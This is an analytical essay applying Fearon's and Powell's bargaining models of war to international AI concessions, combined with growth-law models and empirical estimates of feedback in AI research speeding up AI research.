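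Some AI concessions are much easier to divide than others. A government can ration chips by the thousand and access to a model by the hour. But half of a model's weights are useless, so the government must hand over the whole model at once or not at all. If a rival demands weights, the government may have nothing smaller to offer, except perhaps an older or weaker model.

Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. Two states that want the same indivisible thing could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and both would do better because they would avoid fighting. But whoever loses the draw may refuse to hand the thing over.

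A jump in the success function p(x) can cause war even if the states can divide the resources as finely as they like, because smaller steps can't break up the jump. In Fearon's example, there is a capital at each end of the territory and a river halfway between them. A state that controls its own side of the river can defend itself, but one that loses any of that side is open to rapid conquest. A's probability of winning therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as its share of the territory passes one half.

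Suppose that A has exactly half, but is better at turning resources into military power and would win 70% of the time. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9 as before, A expects 6 from a war and 5 from keeping its half, while B expects 2 from a war. If A could take 0.65 and stop there, A would have 6.5 and B 3.5, so both would do better than in a war. But once A is across the river, B can't stop it from taking everything. B would have 0.35 for one period and nothing afterwards, so it fights.

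Mountains, fortifications and strategic heights such as the Golan may create real jumps. Fearon also mentions a suggestion by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner that leaders may imagine a jump that isn't there, believing that they have a chance with what they hold now but that the enemy would crush them if they conceded any more. This seems a serious possibility with AI, since much of the public argument is about thresholds. A government that believes a rival will become unstoppable at some level of capability has the same reason to fight as one that faces a real jump.

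A steep slope and a jump are hard to tell apart in practice. With b = 3, a transfer of 0.02 raises A's chance of winning by 0.06. If the states can spread the transfer over several periods, the change is a slope that B can accept, but if they have to make it all at once, B's chance of winning suddenly falls by 0.06.

### How large a jump has to be

In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if A is dissatisfied and δ is close enough to 1. This would be alarming, since small jumps are probably common, but Powell shows that the result depends on how Fearon models the losses from war. Fearon's c is a one-off loss, while the winner's prize lasts forever. With c = 1, the loss is 10% of the prize if δ is 0.9, 1% if δ is 0.99, and almost nothing for a very patient state. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, now and in the future.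 Under that assumption, the loss is the same share of the prize however patient the states are.

His general condition for war covers any shift in power, whether or not a concession causes it. Suppose A is about to become stronger. Write V for the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, and M for the amount that a state can secure by fighting. To stop B from attacking while B still has the better odds, A can offer B at most everything in the current period, plus whatever A will be unable to take for itself later. If B can secure more than that by fighting, no credible offer will satisfy it. Rearranged, the condition is:

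δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)]

War is certain if power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the value that the states save by not fighting.

In the earlier example, war destroys 20% of the value and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, fighting now is worth 3.2 to B. A can offer B everything for one period and 0.28 per period after that, which is worth 3.52, so they can avoid war. If δ is 0.95, fighting now is worth 6.4 to B and A's best offer is worth only 6.32, so B attacks. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.7, A could offer B enough to prevent war at any discount factor.

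Part of A's difficulty is that it will be rich later but can't pay B out of that wealth today. Powell notes in a later survey of this work, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that anything that increases what the rising side can commit to paying, such as loans or foreign aid, makes war less likely.

For very patient states, the condition becomes simple. War is certain if the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of value that survives a war (1 − d), is greater than d. In other words, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d):

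| Fraction of value that war destroys (d) | Jump in A's chance of winning that ensures war, d/(1 − d) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 0.02 | from 0.50 to 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | from 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | from certain defeat to certain victory |

No jump is large enough to meet the condition if war would destroy more than half of the value, but even a slight jump meets it if war would destroy very little. The amount war would destroy therefore matters as much as the size of the jump, and it is not obvious how much a "war" over AI would destroy. An exchange of nuclear weapons would destroy far more than half of what the two states value, while sabotage of a data centre might destroy very little.

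The threshold depends on B, the state that loses power by conceding, making the offers. In later bargains, B then keeps everything saved by avoiding war, which helps offset its loss of power. If A, the dissatisfied state, makes the offers instead, it leaves B with no more than B could get by fighting, so B has nothing to offset that loss. Powell finds that a jump of any size, including one below the threshold, can then cause war, even when war destroys a fixed fraction of the value.

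In the intermediate case where B expects to keep half of the surplus in later bargains, the same calculation gives a threshold half as large, or 0.125 when d is 0.2. A giver with a strong position in future negotiations can therefore make a larger concession than one that expects to accept whatever terms it is offered.

Powell himself has doubts about whether shifts of this size are realistic. His condition seems to require a very large shift within one period, and a state that sees one coming can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power tend to limit what their successors can do, even when this somewhat hurts their own interests. But an election can change control of a legislature overnight, and Powell accepts that such evidence is of little use for understanding settings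 with weak institutions.

Civil wars are a closer comparison. In a random sample of 30 of the 139 civil wars that began after 1945, James Fearon and David Laitin found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war. A third party can shift power quickly by changing sides, a possibility that a model with only two states leaves out. The evidence makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how often it causes wars between great powers.

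### What the models assume

The model assumes that both states know everything relevant, including the success function, each other's costs and how much each cares about the future. But neither the United States nor China knows how a given AI capability would affect a war between them. This uncertainty makes gradual demands riskier, because A has to guess how large a demand B will tolerate and may ask for too much.

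The models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that when a state is divided, its government may prefer war to a deal that would be better for the country as a whole. This can happen if winning the war would make the government more likely to stay in office, since the opposition can't credibly promise to share the benefits of peace after it takes over. With AI, domestic politics could instead favor concessions. Companies that profit from sales today may press for concessions even if the state will be weaker later as a result.

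In Fearon's model, war is a lottery that eliminates one side and ends the game. Fearon reports very similar results when war only produces a new division and bargaining continues from there, so this assumption may not matter much. Perhaps more important, the model predicts that very weak states will surrender without fighting, but Finland and Poland both fought in 1939. Fearon suggests several possible reasons, such as hope that other powers would intervene, concern for reputation, or leaders whose interests differed from those of their citizens.

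Fearon's model and Powell's condition also leave out the cost of staying armed. In a separate model, Powell lets states choose how much to spend on their armed forces. If the states are very patient, at least one prefers war, even without a shift in power, whenever war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together must spend on deterrence forever. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A long and expensive AI race could also make war tempting, even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

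Finally, B concedes in these models because A threatens to fight, but many capability concessions are made without such a threat. A government that sells chips for export revenue can usually stop selling without risking war, so the proof that appeasement beats fighting does not justify the sale. It has to weigh the revenue against weaker terms in every later bargain. If it thinks a jump or tipping point may be near, it has a strong reason to stop well short of it, because small concessions may not appease a rival that is already past that point.

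## How self-improvement changes the effect of a small transfer

A transfer of AI technology saves the recipient the time it would have needed to make the same progress alone. The amount of time saved doesn't depend on how fast AI improves afterwards. But if AI research speeds up, each week saved gives the recipient more capability, and the transfer shifts the odds of a war further than it did at first.

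One can work out how much further by combining a growth law from economics with the bargaining models of the political scientists Fearon and Powell. The derivation is original, and its results about concessions appear in none of the works named here.

### The growth law

Let A be the level of AI technology, measured for example by how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. The law is:

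dA/dt = kA^φ

The left side is the amount research adds to the level each year. The input factor k is how fast a state's chips, staff and data let its research move at a given level. The feedback exponent φ is the percentage by which research output rises when the level rises by 1%. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(φ−1).

The economist Charles Jones proposed a law of this kind in 1995 for technology in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and distinguish three regimes. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, so the acceleration sustains itself. Starting from a level of 1 with k = 1, AI reaches 3.6 after 1.8 years if φ is 0.5, about 6 if φ is 1, and 100 if φ is 1.5.

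*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how the exponent φ can change when AI takes over the research. In Jones's law, ideas get harder to find as technology improves, which makes the exponent 1 − β for some positive β. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate some effort, so output rises only in proportion to their number raised to the power λ. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ is 0.5. If AI does the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour from the same chips, the amount of research labour also depends on the level of technology. This adds λ to the exponent, which becomes 1 + λ − β, or 1.2. The effect of the same transfer could therefore fade if a state made the transfer before automation, but compound if it did so afterwards.

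Taken literally, the law implies that when φ is above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date, two years from the start in the example with φ = 1.5. Forethought's paper expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this. The law may still describe growth over a long period before something stops that growth.

### What becomes of a small head start

Suppose two states have the same k and φ, and one is 1% ahead. The follower will reach the leader's present level after a short delay, and will then stay behind by that same delay because both states obey the same law. The gap at any later date is therefore the amount the leader gained over the preceding period of that length.

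By the time T, the amount the leader adds per day has grown by a factor of (A(T)/A(0))^φ, while the level itself has grown by A(T)/A(0). Dividing the one by the other gives the lead in percentage terms:

lead at T = initial lead × (A(T)/A(0))^(φ−1)

After 100-fold growth, a 1% lead shrinks to 0.1% if φ is 0.5, stays at 1% if φ is 1, and grows to 10% if φ is 1.5. The input factor drops out of the formula, so more chips on both sides would produce these leads sooner without changing their size.

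The factor (A(T)/A(0))^(φ−1) is also the growth rate at T divided by the growth rate at the start. A small lead therefore grows or shrinks in proportion to the growth rate, so people can use the formula without having an opinion about φ.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates the period after AI has taken over all AI research, with the amount of computing power held fixed. It concludes that progress over a year could easily average more than three times the recent pace and might average more than ten times, but would not reach thirty times without a major change in how AI works. At three times the recent pace, a follower three months behind would lack progress that now takes nine months. At ten times, it would lack progress that now takes thirty months, which is a large gap given that about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from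 ChatGPT.

The formula holds only for small leads. For larger ones, the growth law has to be solved separately for each state. Here the leader starts at 1.1, the follower at 1, and both have k = 1:

| Years from the start | Leader's level ÷ follower's, φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.5 |
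| 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 208.5 |

With φ at 1.5, the lead barely changes for a year and a half, then grows explosively within months. A giver that watched only the ratio would have had little warning.

### The lag in time does not grow

With equal inputs, a leader whose AI improves faster gains no time on its rival. When φ = 1.5, the follower starts 34 days behind and is still 34 days behind when the leader is 208.5 times as advanced. The lag also stays constant at about 35 days when φ = 1 and about 36 days when φ = 0.5.

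This holds for any form of the law, as long as each state's progress depends only on its own level of technology and both states progress equally fast at any given level. The follower then passes every milestone the leader passed, in the same order and at the same intervals.

Amadori and colleagues claim that even a small lead at automated AI research can become insurmountable. With equal inputs, the follower never catches up in any regime, so this is trivially true of every lead. Whether a lead matters depends on what the leader can do before the follower reaches the same level. A lag of 34 days might be long enough to disable a rival's data centres but too short to build an army of robots. If AI has a ceiling, the leader will approach it first, and the follower will be almost level about a month later, unless the leader has done something irreversible by then.

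Another advantage of the lag is that, unlike the ratio, it doesn't depend on how anyone measures AI. Forethought's paper on dynamics points out that the same chess games show programs improving roughly linearly on Elo, the usual rating scale, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. If A is algorithmic efficiency, a 10% head start is worth about 0.6 points, less than the one point between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A 208.5-fold lead is worth about 35 points, roughly twice the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8, which is a very big gap but smaller than "208.5 times" makes it sound.

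### When the two states have different inputs

Rivals rarely have the same chips, staff and data, and a difference in k can matter more than the transfer.

If φ is below 1, the ratio of the two states' technology levels tends towards (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−φ)), whatever levels they started with. A state with twice the input factor ends up with four times the technology if φ is 0.5, and with 32 times if φ is 0.8. A transfer of weights or knowledge changes only the starting level, so its effect on the ratio fades. Chips raise k, so their effect is permanent as long as the recipient keeps its extra inputs, and it is larger the closer φ is to 1. A government that believes feedback is weak therefore has reason to worry more about a steady flow of chips than about a stolen model.

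However, extra chips do not change the regime. In the simplest version of its model, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that a higher rate of progress at a given level does not change the threshold for self-amplifying growth. The model's parameter values are illustrative, but the result also holds for the growth law used here, where k and φ are separate.

If φ is exactly 1, a transfer that raises the recipient's level by 10% keeps it permanently 10% above where it would have been. Any difference in k still eventually outweighs the transfer, because the state with more inputs grows at a faster exponential rate.

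If φ is above 1, the starting level can decide the outcome. The recipient overtakes a giver that is ahead only if its current growth rate, k·A^(φ−1), exceeds the giver's, because under this law the state that grows faster now will keep growing faster. A recipient with more inputs can therefore fail to catch up if it starts too far behind.

Take a giver with a level of 1 and k = 1, and a recipient with a level of 0.24 and k = 2. The giver hands over technology that raises the recipient's level by 0.02:

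| φ | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Recipient overtakes after 1.02 years | Recipient overtakes after 0.98 years |
| 1 | Recipient overtakes after 1.43 years | Recipient overtakes after 1.35 years |
| 1.5 | Recipient never overtakes | Recipient overtakes after 1.92 years |

In the first two rows, the same thing would have happened without the transfer, only a few weeks later. In the last row, the transfer changes who wins the race. With φ at 1.5 and twice the giver's inputs, the recipient needs a quarter of the giver's level to grow as fast as the giver, and the transfer takes it from just below a quarter to just above. This is the clearest case of a very small concession being decisive, even though the giver is four times as advanced at the time.

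This case is less alarming than it looks for two reasons. First, the transfer changes the outcome only if the recipient is already close to the threshold. A recipient starting at 0.15 would still be well short of it after the same transfer, and one starting at 0.35 would overtake the giver without the transfer. Second, the recipient overtakes the giver only after both states have reached about 660 times the giver's original level. If AI hit a ceiling at 100 times that level, the giver would reach it first, with or without the transfer.

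### From a lead in AI to the odds of war

To connect capability to power, suppose that AI alone decides wars, so that x is the recipient's share of the two states' combined AI. This overstates the role of AI, but it shows the most that feedback could do. In a footnote, Fearon suggests a convenient family of success functions:

p(x) = x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

The exponent a is the slope at parity. With a = 1, the function is p(x) = x.

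A transfer made today affects the odds on every later date, and growth in the meantime may have enlarged or shrunk the lead it created. If the states start near parity with equal k, the slope of the later odds with respect to today's share is:

a × (A(T)/A(0))^(φ−1)

With a = 1 and 100-fold growth, the slope is 0.1 if φ is 0.5, 1 if φ is 1, and 10 if φ is 1.5. Feedback in AI research therefore affects the bargain as a change in military technology would. If φ is below 1, growth flattens the success function, as in the case where Fearon's states settle on a stable division. If φ is above 1, growth steepens it and can create the tipping point at which one state slowly absorbs the other. This takes longer where military conditions favour the defender. If φ is 1.5, for example, an initial slope of 0.5 becomes steep only after more than fourfold growth.

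In the example with a 10% head start and φ = 1.5, the leader's chance of winning a war under p(x) = x is 0.52 at the start. It rises to 0.60 after 1.5 years, 0.78 after 1.8 years and 0.995 after 1.9 years. If the leader gave away its 10% head start at the beginning, its chance would stay at 0.5, which is two percentage points lower at the start and nearly fifty lower after 1.9 years.

### Whether the cost is unbounded

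Even when φ is above 1, the total loss from a tiny concession is limited to what the giver holds. That loss could still be infinite if a nation's survival has no finite value, but this doesn't favour refusing the concession, because refusal may also put survival at risk.

The loss *per unit conceded* can grow without limit, but only near parity, where the slope keeps rising as long as growth continues. In the example with φ = 1.5 and a giver that starts at 1, a transfer that raises the recipient's starting level from 0.95 to 1.05 raises its chance of winning, measured 1.9 years later, from 30% to 79%. A transfer of the same size that raises the starting level from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that chance from about 1% to 2%.

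In a strict explosion, where A goes to infinity, the success function approaches a step at parity, the point where both sides grow at the same rate. If φ is 1.5 and the recipient has twice the giver's inputs, that point is at a quarter of the giver's level. The side growing faster at the start wins, however small its lead, so a concession that leaves the giver ahead barely reduces its chance of winning. Strong feedback therefore makes some small concessions far more dangerous and others nearly harmless, and the giver has to know which kind it is making.

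Real AI development will not reach a strict explosion because each round of improvement takes time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Forethought's paper on dynamics proves that A can reach infinity on a definite date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise A can still grow faster than exponentially, but it stays finite.

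The delay makes a large difference to small leads. If both states improve their AI only once every three months, each time by the amount the growth law gives for their current level, and φ is 1.5, the state that starts 10% ahead has 1.34 times the other's capability level after two years and 2.6 times after three. If improvement were continuous, both states' levels would reach infinity by the end of the second year.

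As long as growth is finite, p(x) stays continuous, so Fearon's result that bargaining can avoid war still applies, but each concession has to be smaller. In the earlier example with p(x) = x and a discount factor of 0.9, the giver tolerated a demand for 0.01 of the total. If the states are at parity and growth before the next round of bargaining multiplies the slope by 10, the giver will tolerate a demand for only 0.0011. If growth multiplies the slope by 100, the limit is 0.00011. In each case, meeting the demand lowers the giver's chance of winning a war by about one percentage point, which is the most it will accept in one round.

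Territory does not grow by itself, so Fearon did not need to consider a lead that widens without further concessions. Suppose the recipient already has a share of 0.6 and the next round of growth will multiply the slope by 10. Even if it demands nothing, it will soon be almost certain to win a war. By Fearon's equation, the giver will stay at peace only if the recipient immediately reduces its share to about 0.51, giving up most of its lead. The recipient could do this by sharing one of its own advances, which would raise the giver's level. Peace is therefore possible, but a state on the verge of dominance would have to help its rival keep up.

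If the recipient won't do that, or if it wants something indivisible or nearly so, such as a set of model weights, the shift in power may be too large to bargain over. Starting from parity, an indivisible transfer of 0.03 raises the recipient's chance of winning by 0.03 with a slope of 1 and by about 0.27 with a slope of 10. The second increase is above Powell's threshold of 0.25 for very patient states when a war destroys 20% of the stakes. With strong feedback, a transfer that would otherwise be too small to fight over can therefore shift power too much for bargaining to work, provided that the states are near parity and most of the growth happens between one round of bargaining and the next.

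### What the model leaves out

The exponent will not stay constant. In its simulations, Forethought assumes that AI software has a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the level at which AI takes over the research, and that returns fall steadily on the way there. A lead would then grow while progress accelerated and shrink while it slowed. A shortage of computing power could end the acceleration much earlier. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), explain that if research needs experiments and thinking in roughly fixed proportions, a growing number of AI researchers will be left waiting for computing power. They add that it is far from obvious that research works this way, since better researchers may choose or design experiments that need less computing power. If research does work this way, φ falls as AI improves,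 the effect of a transfer fades, and the lead depends on inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the exponent could fall. AI may speed up work on some algorithms but not others. If a developer needs both kinds, progress is rapid only until the algorithms AI doesn't help with become a bottleneck. They also distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from broader abilities. A recipient could gain a huge lead in improving algorithms but a much smaller one in abilities that would help it win a war.

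The model also assumes that the two states learn nothing from each other after the transfer. If most new ideas come from published work that both can read, faster progress brings more ideas to both. The leader's advantage in ideas hardly grows, while each week brings more new ideas than the last, so the lag shrinks. Growing inputs also shorten the lag. If both states triple their k, a lag of 34 days falls to about 11.

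Other omissions make the model understate the effect of a transfer. For example, it treats a state's inputs as fixed, although better AI earns money that pays for more chips. If k rises in proportion to A^0.4 for this reason, an exponent of 0.7 behaves like one of 1.1, and a lead that the model predicts will fade grows instead. Data centres take time to build, so this feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that AI companies already benefit from it.

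The closest published model, in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American policy institute RAND, centres on these economic loops. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in technology, in the use of AI across the economy, in hardware and sometimes in capital. Wider use of AI yields experience that improves the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and in some of them imitation and slow investment wore away the lead. In others, a modest lead grew until the follower could no longer compete, sometimes without any self-sustaining acceleration in AI research.

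Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it works reliably, so his results describe a case that favours the leader. They still show that φ below 1 does not by itself make a concession safe. But they suggest that a state falling behind in this slower way has a real chance to recover if it acts while the gap is small. He finds that intervention does much less against a lead that grows through AI research, once that process is under way.

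## How strong the feedback in AI research is

Two recent estimates of whether φ exceeds 1 differ, but both could be right because they concern different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration at present, while AI helps human researchers. Forethought thinks it will probably be strong enough once AI does all of the research. A concession made today would take effect while AI is still helping researchers and might still matter after it has replaced them.

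Both groups estimate the strength of the loop that runs from better AI to more research and back to better AI. Write r for the further improvement, in per cent, that AI eventually gains from the extra research that a 1% improvement makes possible. If r is 0.5, each round of improvement leads to another half as large, and the process fades. If r is above 1, each round leads to a larger one. Converting r into the feedback exponent also requires β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find:

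φ = 1 + β(r − 1)

So φ exceeds 1 whenever r does, by an amount that depends on β. When r is 2, φ is 2 if β is 1 but only 1.25 if β is 0.25.

### While people still direct the research

Cunningham and colleagues get r by multiplying three numbers.

The first is the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Estimates from 2024 suggest that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. AI companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown a little over threefold. If effort has to triple for efficiency to triple, the return is 1.

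The second number, the response of research effort to AI capability, is the percentage increase in the research a developer gets done when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence about this number.

The third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Its value is 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.065 points. It comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing, on the assumption that better algorithms help a model as much as the equivalent increase in computing would.

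The second number is unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for r to reach 1. An additional index point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Anthropic would have had to become 15% more productive at research by switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of r from recent models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when it was still unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers put their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so r is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

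That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The fourfold gain is what engineers reported about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers merge eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though more code is a poor measure of more research. The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed too. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which publishes the index, estimated in 2026 that efficiency grows tenfold a year if one counts every stage of training. With the same growth in inputs, that would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives:

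| Gain in research productivity over the 16 points | r if algorithmic efficiency triples every year | r if it grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 8-fold | 0.8 | 1.8 |

In the middle column, r stays below 1 even with the eightfold figure, and research productivity would have to rise almost twelvefold for r to reach 1. In the last column, the engineers' own estimate is enough to reach that threshold. The conclusion that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends at least as much on how fast algorithms have been improving as on how much AI helps researchers.

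The last column probably overstates r, though, because it combines a recent estimate of progress with older growth rates for staff and chips. OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months of 2026. If research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, the return to it is lower.

All of the table's entries are also too high if what engineers report applies only to their own part of the work. Research needs computing power as well as people, and Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people account for a third of research effort and become four times as productive, total effort rises by a factor of only 1.6, and r falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

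On the other hand, an average over 16 points doesn't show recent changes. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would be the same, but r would have risen from about 0.4 to about 1.1. Developers could already have crossed the threshold without this calibration showing it.

Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. OpenAI's growing use of AI for coding suggests that the company finds it increasingly valuable. In comparisons by Anthropic, Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers about half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. A constant response would also be odd, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

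They list several reasons why this might not continue. AI systems that optimise algorithms on their own tend to find the easy gains and then stall. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and some of those gains, such as those from filtering out low-quality text, can happen only once. In their note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and don't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

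### After AI takes over the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would speed up if each doubling of the software's efficiency took less than twice as much work as the one before, and slow down if it took more. For example, if one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency, the same chips can run two AI researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two of them need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds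 up.

In these terms, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. People can estimate r from the period before any automation by comparing a field's progress with the growth in its number of researchers. Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software, with central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. The image recognition estimate has the best data, but its plausible range is still 0.8 to 2.4.

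From these figures, Forethought arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software under recent conditions, and lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. Its later paper, which simulates the period after full automation, goes through the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
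| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| New algorithms have to work on hardware of the same scale | 1.7 |
| The easiest ideas will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are larger than the gap between the final figure and 1. The second matters most. Forethought multiplies by 2, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5, with more weight on the experiments. If it had used 1.7, the calculation would give 1.0, which is the threshold. Without this adjustment, it would give 0.6.

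Forethought reflects this uncertainty by varying r between 0.4 and 3.6 in its simulations, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. It defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It guesses that software progress would then immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers gave estimates that imply a speed-up of about 10 times when asked directly and about 28 times when asked about each source of the gain. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements by then.

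The simulations give a 57% chance that software improvements alone will compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one, and an 18% chance that they will compress at least ten. The chance of getting three years of progress within four months is about 40%.

These results depend less on r than one might expect, because most of the gain comes from the initial speedup, and r mainly determines how long the fast progress lasts. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so software that improves eight times as fast produces four years of overall progress in a year, even if the pace never increases again. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling after automation takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. AI software still becomes about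 30 times better in a little under a year.

The simulations are too cautious in holding the number of chips fixed. But they assume that nobody pauses to check what the AI is doing and that increases in effective compute keep improving capabilities as they have in the past. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. The simulations also assume full automation, so they don't estimate the probability that it will happen by any particular date.

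### The dispute over computing for experiments

Many people who doubt that r will exceed 1 expect automated researchers to run short of computing power for experiments. In the mild version of this objection, thinking and computing each contribute a fixed share, so more thinking always helps, but not as much as more of both. If thinking's share is a half, as in Forethought's median case, r is 1.2. If its share is a third, roughly the share of model development costs that goes to salaries, and nothing else changes, r is 0.8. Whether r exceeds 1 can therefore depend on which of these two plausible shares is used.

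Feedback in AI research would be severely limited if thinking can't easily replace computing. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, adding researchers without more computing power can't raise the speed of progress beyond a certain maximum. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that maximum using estimates from other parts of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. The full range of published estimates gives maximums from about 2 to about 100 times today's speed.

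Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Computing has become much cheaper relative to AI researchers' salaries. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending towards computing. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's ratio of research computing to staff with the relative price of the two.

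Using raw computing as the input, Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. But companies now train much larger models, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model costs more than it used to, even though computing is cheaper. When they instead used the number of such experiments as the input, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

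More data of the same kind might not settle the matter. The first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below 1 even with a margin of two standard errors either way, using the larger of the reported errors. The two results differ because the models are based on different assumptions about what research requires, and it is hard to tell from the data which assumption is correct.

Whitfill and Wu also had little data on how companies divide their computing between research and training. They had one report, which put OpenAI's ratio of research to training at one to three in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, because they depend only on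 changes over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the second one badly wrong.

Forethought gives several reasons why chips may limit AI research less than machines limit a factory:

- Estimates from manufacturing come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. Automation could change it by a factor of thousands.
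- Those estimates are about hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.
- As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given kind.
- Developers could turn to methods that need little computing, such as improving the software that surrounds a model.

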